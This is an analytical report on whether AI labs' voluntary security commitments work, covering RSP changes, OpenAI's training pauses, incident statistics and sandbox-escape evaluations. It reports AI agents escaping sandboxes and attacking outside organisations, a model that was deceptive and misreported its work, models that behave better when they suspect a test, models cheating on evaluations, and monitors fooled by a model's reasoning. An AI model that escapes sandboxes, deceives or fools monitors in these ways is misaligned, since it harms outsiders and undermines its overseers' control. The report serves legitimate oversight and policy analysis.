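| Lab | What its framework asks for | Reported standing |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Slightly above SL2 if a model gives dangerous help with cyberattacks, SL3 if it greatly speeds up AI research, SL4 if it can automate that research | No rating reported |
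| Anthropic | Maintaining or improving the company's own ASL-3 protections | At or just below SL3 |
| OpenAI | Security controls, including independent audits, once a model reaches High | At or just below SL3 |

The press reports include ratings for OpenAI and Anthropic, but both companies define their requirements in their own terms, not by RAND's levels. Anthropic's ASL-3, for example, is not RAND's SL3. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels in its framework, but the reports don't include a rating for it. Its levels are also only recommendations, and the Future of Life Institute points out that the company adopted RAND's goals for each level without the list of concrete measures.

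Google DeepMind's scale still gives a rough idea of how the other two labs would do. Level 3 would be enough for a model that is dangerous only because of its hacking skills, barely enough for one that greatly speeds up AI research, and too low for one that automates it. In November, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. Google DeepMind and Anthropic define their thresholds differently, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic needs level 4, but it suggests that the labs may need much better security soon.

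The rating doesn't show that either company broke its commitment. In 2023, both promised to keep unreleased weights in an "appropriately secure environment", but they didn't specify which attackers it should stop. A lab could argue that level 3 is appropriate because level 5 would be extremely difficult to reach. Critics could reply that appropriate security depends on what the weights are worth to a thief, and that their value has risen. Two days before the Financial Times report, the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption.

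If the promise had named a level of security, it would be much easier to settle whether the labs kept it. Outsiders would still need someone to measure the labs' security, but they would know what level to check for.

### What documents can and cannot reveal

Reading a lab's documents works well when the promise concerns a document. It revealed that some labs had not published the frameworks they promised in Seoul, and it can show when a company quietly changes a clause or leaves out who is responsible for a decision. It takes few resources, and anyone can repeat it without the company's permission. If a lab has published nothing about a commitment two years after making it, that is a good reason to ask questions.

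Wang and colleagues' scoring is much worse at showing whether a protection works than whether it exists. Anthropic was the only company to earn their point for an insider-threat programme. Less than two years after the period they studied, the company acknowledged that it wasn't well enough protected against sophisticated insiders. The point and the admission can both be correct, because the indicator left out the word "robust" from the original promise and covered only whether a programme existed.

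Scorers can also miss gaps in what a safeguard covers. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could truthfully have written that it monitored agents live, without mentioning that its hacking tests were an exception. A scorer checking for live monitoring would presumably have given it credit. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, but even a truthful report would have been misleading here.

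Sometimes the company is also mistaken, as Anthropic was when it wrongly believed its test environments were offline. Any document it published about this in the spring of 2026 would have been wrong without anyone lying, and a scorer would have had no reason to doubt it. Only someone who tested the connection or read the logs could have found the error.

Grading companies on their documents also rewards them for writing more, which is partly good because disclosure is valuable in itself. But a company that wants a better grade can hire policy writers more quickly than it can rebuild its network. A company that describes its failures in detail may also give graders more to criticise than one that says nothing.

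Six companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of December 2026. The auditors could avoid some of these problems if the companies let them look at more than policies. For each hacking test, a lab could record who confirmed that the sandbox was closed and when, and how long staff took to stop the run after an alert. An auditor could then compare a random sample of these records with the network logs.

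## Do costly promises survive competition between labs?

An auditor can find out that a lab has broken a promise, but the lab still has to decide whether the promise is worth keeping. That decision is hardest when keeping the promise takes money and time that a rival is spending on its next model. In February 2026, before competition had forced it to choose, Anthropic gave up a promise to pause. OpenAI had left itself room to lower its requirements, but it stopped some of its training in July.

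### Who pays for a breach?

A company that cares only about money will buy a protection if:

cost of the protection < drop in the probability of a breach × loss from a breach

The company counts its own losses, such as the cost of repairs and departing customers. For society as a whole, the same inequality would use everyone's losses, including those of a company like Hugging Face, which had no say in the test that harmed it.

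As an invented example, suppose better isolation for tests costs $30 million a year and cuts the yearly risk of a breach from 5 percent to 1 percent. A breach would cost the company $400 million and outsiders $1.5 billion. The company would save 4 percent of $400 million, or $16 million a year on average, so it doesn't buy the protection. But outsiders would save another $60 million a year, and the total saving of $76 million is well above the $30 million cost.

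A public promise can close this gap if breaking it would hurt the company. Here the gap is $14 million, so the prospect of a modest loss of trust would be enough to close it.

Delay makes the promise much more expensive. Suppose the work also delays a new model by a month. If every lab waits, most customers buy a month later and the company loses $10 million. If a rival doesn't wait, customers switch and the company loses $90 million.

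| Situation | Cost to the company | Company's saving | Cost to society | Society's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | $30 million | $16 million | $30 million | $76 million |
| One month's delay, rivals wait too | $40 million | $16 million | $40 million | $76 million |
| One month's delay, a rival carries on | $120 million | $16 million | $40 million | $76 million |

In the last case, society still loses $40 million, because the other $80 million goes to the rival. But the company now loses $104 million, so it will keep its promise only if breaking it would cost more than that.

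The labs' best objection is that the rival may be careless, and its own breaches may become more likely if the delay sends it more business. In this example, the benefit to society would disappear if the rival's yearly risk rose by about 1.9 percentage points, assuming its breaches did the same damage. A lab that pauses alone can therefore make things worse, but a lab that uses this argument should estimate how much riskier its rival would become.

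Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that everyone may be safer if the labs slow down together, but no lab can risk going first. Competition is only part of the problem. Even when rivals also wait, the company in the example pays $40 million to save itself $16 million, because most of the benefit goes to outsiders. An agreement between labs would remove the fear of losing customers, but it wouldn't give them a reason to care about everyone else's losses.

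Cost figures are scarce. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of running the monitored models. It also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure for the delays, which may well be the largest cost.

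### Pledges that gave way

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk. However, Anthropic's and OpenAI's own statements support the finding about them.

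In October 2024, Anthropic summarised its commitment as "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates the company's own plans from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

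The new policy still includes promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have strong protections, it will also delay to catch up on safety.

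The list doesn't include a promise to delay when a close competitor has weak protections. That is the expensive case in the table, and probably the one where outsiders most need a promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments tied to competitors.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because its capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, government action had been slow, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Its main argument was that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

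These are serious reasons, but Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected keeping it to become too burdensome. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely regard this as breaking its commitments, and some now think any lab's safety promises are worthless. That conclusion goes too far, since Anthropic announced the change openly and explained it, but outsiders can place little reliance on a promise that a company can rewrite before it becomes hard to keep.

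On 14 May 2025, in an earlier change more closely related to cyber risk, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard has to stop. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but after the change it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic began applying ASL-3 protections the same month.

Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers the standard addressed mostly didn't depend on theft. It didn't cite competition. Its argument may be right, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic changed the standard for that reason or because it was hard to meet. The change also means that Anthropic didn't admit to breaching the standard when it said in August 2026 that it wasn't adequately protected against sophisticated insiders.

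OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics had seized on this line. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. The clause permits weaker protections, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has adopted them.

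The evidence on the other two labs is thinner. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had retreated from its own, but their main findings don't quote the clauses that changed.

The reviewers think promises that depend on competitors encourage a race to the bottom. But a lab that promises to match careful rivals could also give those rivals a reason to be careful. For that to work, each lab would have to know what the others were doing. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know this, and since labs publish so little about their security, its promise to match them may rarely apply.

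### Why OpenAI stopped

The evidence that labs will accept delays comes mainly from OpenAI. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

The breach is the best explanation for this pause. OpenAI later described the pause as carrying out its commitment to slow or stop work on systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard. Altman wrote that the company had "always said" it would act if capabilities outran safety. If so, that promise already applied in June, when staff saw a warning and let the test continue.

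Political pressure explains less. TechSpot notes that Senator Bernie Sanders warned AI companies to slow down or face action in the Senate little more than a week before OpenAI announced its slowdown. But Altman had already spoken about the training pause in July, so the threat can only have affected the later announcement and what OpenAI did afterward.

A prior promise probably mattered more when OpenAI slowed work on Astra on 7 August. The model might have reached the Critical cyber threshold, at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing its own model over cyber concerns. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

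Still, the Hugging Face breach was less than a month old, and OpenAI itself gave both developments as reasons for slowing down. The delay was also short. GPT-6 Astra launched less than four weeks later, on 3 September, though at first only for a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI decided for itself when Astra was safe enough. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests with its usual safeguards off, and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Both results can be true because they come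 from different tests, but a company that chooses the tests for ending its own pause can choose ones its model will pass.

OpenAI slowed down while its main rival, Anthropic, declined to. In mid-August, Anthropic said its most capable models didn't need a pause as long as the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is good evidence that competition doesn't always prevent a lab from slowing down.

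OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. If these researchers are hard to replace, ignoring safety does more harm to the company itself, and a pause can be in its interest even if it never promised one.

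OpenAI paused again in September, after a model in training got past its network restrictions. This time it stopped training, evaluations and tool use for its most powerful models. OpenAI told the Associated Press it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to have to pause again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

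Fear of federal regulation does not explain that pause well, because President Trump was saying at about the same time that the US would not be "putting on brakes". State lawmakers were a more plausible threat. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published on 3 September, the lead sponsors of state AI laws had called the summer's incidents a warning shot. But the pause came days after a new incident, and OpenAI mainly cited safeguards in explaining it.

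On 28 September, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its new head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, it was more deceptive than its predecessor, pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. Astra was a different model from the one in the 20 September incident.

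Of all these decisions, OpenAI's shelving of the model looks most like a company enforcing a standard before anything went wrong. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and it would first hurt OpenAI's own customers, who can leave. A promise is therefore less necessary to make a company hold back such a model than to make it protect outsiders from its tests. The decision also came three days after embarrassing disclosures about US government websites, so public pressure may have contributed.

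OpenAI acknowledges that stricter protections slow its releases. On 1 September, it said it had delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested those protections. So far, the company has shown that it will accept delays of weeks, but it hasn't had to choose between breaking a promise and falling a year behind.

### Asking everyone to slow down

Labs find it easier to support a slowdown that includes their competitors. On 4 June, before any of the year's break-ins were public, Anthropic called for the world to have an option to slow or pause frontier development. The incidents can't explain that call, which came from a worry about AI designing its own successors. Days later, Amodei wrote that transparency laws weren't enough and called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous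 AI* (2026).

The staff petition "Pacing the Frontier" was published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. Fortune reported that more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The request was mainly about AI that automates AI research, though the breach may have helped attract signatures.

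OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, which OpenAI helped write. In September, Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's proposal for the industry to slow down until safety measures could keep pace.

These calls are weak evidence that a lab would keep an expensive promise if its rivals didn't. The petition's signatories say that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one lab from slowing down. In the invented example, waiting costs the company $10 million if everyone waits and $90 million if a rival doesn't, so it could sincerely ask for a common rule and still refuse to wait alone.

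The Future of Life Institute made a similar complaint about the calls for a pause that Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had made by early summer. These calls would take effect only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. The companies also hadn't defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

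Still, a lab that publicly asks for regulation may get it, and will find it harder to oppose later. Calls for regulation are therefore worth more than a general statement of concern, but less than OpenAI's two-week pause.

### The case for voluntary measures

Speed is the clearest advantage of voluntary measures. Within a month of discovering its part in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had paused training, tightened the isolation of its test environments and extended its monitoring. No legislature could have passed a rule that quickly. Amodei also complains that legislation is slow, but he concludes that governments should start sooner.

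Labs also know things about their systems that a regulator would find hard to learn. OpenAI's new monitoring uses detectors to inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text, then passes anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. An outsider could demand that a lab detect violations quickly, but would have struggled to design that system without access to the models.

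Damage to a company's reputation can close part of the gap between its own loss from a breach and the total loss to everyone. The company in the example would buy the protection immediately and without a promise only if its own loss from a breach exceeded $750 million instead of $400 million. Lost staff, wary investors and angry customers could plausibly add that much at a company preparing to sell shares, but only if people hear about the breach.

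Only a few companies lead the field, and they deal with one another repeatedly. A lab might hold back a model this month because it expects a rival to do the same next month, and a lab that exploits someone else's pause can't expect the same restraint in return. Such cooperation only works if each company can see what the others are doing and cares about future dealings. It would break down if a lab believed that automating AI research first would give it a permanent lead, and the people who signed the petition are worried about that race.

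Voluntary measures can also become law. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. According to Anthropic, the ideas behind these policies informed laws in California and New York, as well as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its existing safety practices matched the new legal requirements in California and the EU.

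Anthropic also says its policy led it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, at a cost it calls reasonable. This is the company's own assessment, but it fits the inequality, since a promise is most likely to survive when keeping it requires little sacrifice. The laws have followed the same pattern. California requires labs to publish a framework and follow it, which most leading labs were already prepared to do, but lets each lab decide whether its framework includes a promise to pause.

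## Do voluntary commitments reduce security failures?

No published study has linked AI companies' safety commitments to the number of security incidents they later have. Existing research mostly scores what companies disclose.

Researchers have measured some of the protections that labs adopted voluntarily. Other industries have run voluntary safety programmes long enough for economists to study the results.

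### What a study would need

Suppose a lab promises to seal its test environments and has fewer break-ins the following year. To credit the promise, a researcher would need to know how many tests the lab ran each year, since fewer tests mean fewer chances for a break-in. The lab would also have to search for break-ins equally hard in both years. Finally, the researcher would need to compare the lab with a similar one that made no promise, in case break-ins fell everywhere for another reason, such as better-behaved models.

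Even counting incidents requires deciding what to include. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an entry in a public AI incident monitor, describes a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot that reached the internet through a configuration flaw during a test. The incident caused no direct harm, so a study that counted only break-ins at outside organisations would leave it out.

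Counting the opportunities for an incident is no easier. Anthropic's four incidents come to about 2.8 per 100,000 of the 141,006 test runs in its first review, but less than one per 100 million of the 481 million transcripts in its second. Runs also differ in length. According to Anthropic, each run that led to a break-in took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A lab that switched to shorter tests might therefore report fewer break-ins per run without being any safer.

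### Three break-ins in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's first review is still the best public count because it gives both the number of incidents and the number of runs. It found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 2.1 per 100,000.

A rate based on only three break-ins is very imprecise. If break-ins happen independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of three gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.62 to 8.77 for the expected number. Dividing by the roughly 141,000 runs gives a rate of between 0.4 and 6.2 per 100,000 runs. The top of that range is about 14 times the bottom.

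Now suppose a new commitment cuts the rate in half, and a researcher compares two periods with equal numbers of runs. If nothing had changed, half of all the break-ins would fall in the earlier period. If the rate had halved, two thirds would. The number of break-ins needed to tell those apart, with an 80 percent chance of success and the usual 5 percent significance level, is approximately

(1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3))² ÷ (2/3 − 1/2)² ≈ 68

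That means about 46 break-ins before the commitment and 23 after it. At 2.1 break-ins per 100,000 runs, a lab would need about 2 million runs in each period, about 15 times as many as Anthropic reviewed. If the true rate is at the bottom of the range, it would need about 10 million runs in each period.

Even if voluntary commitments stopped break-ins entirely, that would be hard to confirm quickly. Anthropic found three break-ins in the 141,006 runs it reviewed. If it reviewed the same number again and found none, the drop could still be due to chance. With an unchanged rate, three break-ins across two equal sets of runs would all fall in the first set one time in eight. Lowering that chance to 5 percent would take about 240,000 new runs without a break-in.

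These calculations are also too optimistic, because the runs weren't independent. Four of the six break-in runs that Anthropic found in its first review attacked the same company. With clusters of four, one and one, the variance of the count is about three times that of a Poisson count (4² + 1² + 1² = 18, divided by 6). A study that counted runs would therefore need roughly three times as many events as one that counted independent incidents.

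The four incidents also share a cause, the open internet connection in one contractor's tests, and closing it would have prevented them all. In one sense, Anthropic's data contain a single failure that happened repeatedly, and more runs in the same faulty set-up would not show how often labs make such mistakes. To measure that, a researcher would have to count test environments and contractors.

Luck also affects what happens within a run. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. But when the company restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs. The original run could easily have ended worse, and a count of incidents wouldn't show how close it came.

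Instead of waiting for 46 break-ins to judge whether a protection works, a lab could get useful numbers much sooner by counting attempts to leave the sandbox, including failed ones. When Anthropic checked recent internal tests, it found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources, but it did find several misconfigurations that models had used without compromising anything outside. Near misses like these are more common than break-ins, so a change in their rate would show up sooner. However, a drop in near misses may not mean a drop in break-ins.

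### Looking harder finds more

A lab can report more break-ins even as its security improves, because it may also get better at detecting them. Suppose a lab has 40 break-ins in one year, detects a quarter of them, and reports 10. The next year, a voluntary commitment reduces the number of break-ins to 20, but new monitoring detects 90 percent of them, so the lab reports 18, which is 80 percent more than the year before.

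Something similar probably explains part of the rise in reported incidents in 2026. Several of the cases that became public after July had happened months earlier, and the labs found them only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted them to search. The rise is therefore poor evidence that the labs' security was getting either worse or better, since nobody knows how many break-ins went unnoticed before anyone looked.

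Detection also varies between models. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the three break-ins it disclosed in July. The live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably. But the monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the case in which Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. If later models become more persuasive, a lab that relies on such monitors could count fewer incidents because it misses more of them.

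Disclosure also affects which incidents researchers can count. A researcher who counted only companies' own announcements would have missed the hijacking of a German-language wiki by OpenAI's agents, which became public through Reuters.

Labs could solve much of this problem by running the same monitor over old and new logs. That would keep the detection rate roughly constant, even if the monitor missed some cases in every period. Anthropic already has the data for this comparison, since its second search used one procedure throughout. It published the serious incidents it found, but monthly counts of boundary violations and total runs would be far more useful for judging whether its new precautions work.

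### Why not compare signatories with everyone else?

All four labs whose models are known to have broken into outside organisations during tests had signed both the White House and Seoul commitments. Someone who compared signatories with other companies might conclude that signing makes break-ins more likely.

It would be a mistake to judge voluntary commitments by comparing the number of accidents at companies that made them with the number at companies that didn't. Governments asked for commitments from the companies with the most capable models, and those companies also run the most hacking tests, so they have more opportunities for accidents.

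Timing makes the comparison even harder. The companies signed in 2023 and 2024, but the earliest known incident dates from late 2025, so there is no record of how often their agents broke into systems before they signed. Protections also benefit companies that didn't promise them. If a contractor seals its test environments at Anthropic's request, every other lab that uses the contractor is better protected.

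The White House Accord may allow a better comparison. Six companies promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, while Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign. If all eight ran the same monitor on their logs from before and after that date, a researcher could compare how much each group changed. For example, if the signatories' rate fell from 4 to 1 per 100,000 and the others' fell from 4 to 3, the researcher could attribute a drop of 2 to the Accord, because the signatories' rate would probably have fallen by 1 without it.

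Eight companies are too few to support much confidence, and Microsoft and Amazon may have stayed out for reasons related to how they build and test models. This would still be better than anything available now, and the labs wouldn't have to publish anything that helps an attacker.

### Removing hacking from a model's training

Labs can measure the effect of a particular protection much more easily than the effect of a promise. For example, in October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

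This is a good design because the comparison version shows how the model would have performed without the removals. The removals doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but it still solved 81 percent. Moonshot's previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3 percent. Without the removals, the new model would have improved on K3 by about 57 percentage points, and the removals reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

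The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding skills. Keeping those skills probably limits how much the method can achieve, since finding flaws in software depends heavily on understanding software. Moonshot's stated aim was also modest, as it only wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

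Moonshot reported that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the same test. A criminal who wanted the strongest freely available model could therefore have downloaded DeepSeek's, so Moonshot's restraint may have prevented few attacks, if any. The benefit would be larger if other developers of open models did the same.

The research organisation FAR.AI found the same problem with the safeguards on models that companies offer as a service. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get past each one's safeguards. An attack counted only if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area, such as cyberattacks. FAR.AI found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the likely cost above $14,000. An attacker could get past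 the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough across every area tested, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone.

All four developers had signed the Seoul commitments, yet their protection differed more than a hundredfold, so the commitments evidently did not set a common minimum. FAR.AI also points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another, so the public's safety from misuse depends largely on the capable model with the weakest safeguards. If OpenAI made its safeguards twice as hard to get past, hardly anything would change for an attacker who was already using Grok.

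### Putting temptation outside the sandbox

Anthropic has tested whether its models leave a sandbox when they find a way out, which is closer to what happened in the 2026 break-ins. In November it reported results from more than 1,800 scenarios in deliberately weakened sandboxes. The model could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

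In 1,800 scenarios, 39 percent is about 700 cases and 3.1 percent is about 56, so chance can't explain the difference. The test also avoids most of the gaps in the real incident record, because Anthropic knows how many opportunities each model had and looks equally hard for violations in all of them.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's sandbox test, which gives a model a routine maintenance job in one of 26 sandboxes. Each sandbox has an easy-to-find weakness, and something outside it would help the model finish the job. The instructions may stress urgency or call for a thorough search, but they never permit the model to leave. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the four newest models looked or tried to look outside in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. They misused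 what they found, in a way no reasonable reading of the task allowed, in 0.6 to 1.6 percent. For Mythos 5 that figure was 25.8 percent.

The new models still look outside quite often, but they have become much less likely to do something clearly forbidden once they are there.

Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in the newer models' outputs, in 43 to 67 percent of scenarios, compared with 29 and 36 percent for the two older models. If a model behaves well because of signs that it is in a test, it might behave worse in real work.

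The suspicion that the models wrote down isn't enough to explain the improvement, though. The worst figures for the new models are 67 percent suspicion and 1.6 percent misuse. Even if every case of misuse happened in runs where the model wrote down no suspicion, the misuse rate in those runs would be 1.6 ÷ 0.33, or just under 5 percent, which is less than a fifth of the overall rate for Mythos 5. But this calculation can't rule out that the models suspected a test without writing it down.

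Anthropic doesn't fully understand the improvement. It credits part of the change to training that discourages crossing boundaries, but Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that this wasn't enough to explain the result for Mythos 5.2. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better in the institute's evaluation because of improved training or awareness of being tested.

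The study's evidence on instructions is easier to interpret, because O'Rahilly and Kaviani tested the same models with and without them. The instructions described the sandbox and gave six rules, such as not using credentials unrelated to the task and stopping to report when something was missing. With these instructions, the models reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96 percent less often. The newest models did so in about 2 percent of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter. Instructions are therefore a simple protection that works best on models that already behave fairly well.

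In August, Anthropic had asked its outside testers to state limits as instructions, so this is one of the few voluntary practices with a measured effect. The result is evidence that the practice works when testers follow it, but it doesn't measure how many of them do.

### From a better score to fewer incidents

A sandbox test measures only one step on the way to an incident. For an agent to harm an outsider, a lab has to run it, the environment has to have an opening, the agent has to use the opening, and nobody can stop it in time. The expected number of incidents is roughly

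runs × share of runs with an opening × chance that the model uses it × chance that nobody stops it

In an invented example, one run in 1,000 gives a model an opening to cause a security incident while nobody is watching. If the model uses such openings 39 percent of the time, a lab that does 100,000 runs should expect 39 incidents. If a later model uses them only 3.1 percent of the time but the lab does 2 million runs, it should expect 62. The lab has more incidents even though the later model is more than 12 times safer in each dangerous situation, because it does 20 times as many runs.

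The chance that a model uses an opening also depends on the situation. Anthropic says, according to Infobae, that the rates in its sandbox test aren't estimates of how often this happens in real use. The real rate could be lower, because the test scenarios deliberately tempt the model, or higher in a hacking test, where the model is instructed to attack something. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 break-in, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

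That is a much smaller improvement than the one in the sandbox scenarios, though the two tests didn't include all the same models. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated, which was true. So the 30 percent figure might overstate the harm they would do to a real company. But they might also convince themselves that the real internet is simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

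Tests can also miss a problem. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of the misbehaviour in its four incidents. The company had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, though it has since added one. A good score on that exercise will show that Anthropic has addressed a known failure, but the next failure may be different.

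Leading models also routinely cheat on tests of their hacking ability, according to a Dreadnode study that Gallagher and colleagues describe, so companies may be overstating what their models can do. A model's score could then fall because it cheats less, even if it is just as able to attack a real system.

Replaying actual incidents comes somewhat closer to measuring outcomes. Anthropic checked whether the protections on its public products would have stopped the three break-ins it disclosed in July. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the system that reviews risky actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. This supports the claim that ordinary customers face less risk than the tests suggest. But a filter that stops only 37 percent of such attacks would still block three out of three one time in 20.

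### What Responsible Care did for chemical plants

Older industries provide the best evidence about voluntary programmes as a whole. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical companies feared for their reputation and expected tougher laws. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and relations with the public. Members had to adopt the codes to stay in the association, but at first nobody outside a company had to check whether it followed them.

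King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the plants of companies in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with those of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that American plants must report by law, adjusted for each plant's size and industry. Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without keeping its commitments.

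A simple comparison of members and non-members has the same problem as one between AI labs, because companies with worse pollution may have had more reason to join. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. To help separate the effect of joining from existing differences between companies, they used characteristics of a firm's other plants to predict whether it would join. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Over the same period, pollution across the whole sample fell by about 4 percent a year.

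The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) reports that membership in the programme reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 percent. That implies that similar plants outside the programme had a little over four per 100 a year.

The programme made pollution worse but accidents much rarer, plausibly because a company bears much of the damage from an explosion. It loses equipment and production, its workers get hurt, and it faces scrutiny from its insurer and the courts. Most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the people who breathe them. Membership may have helped companies prevent accidents, which they already had good reason to do, while giving them a good reputation that reduced the pressure to cut emissions.

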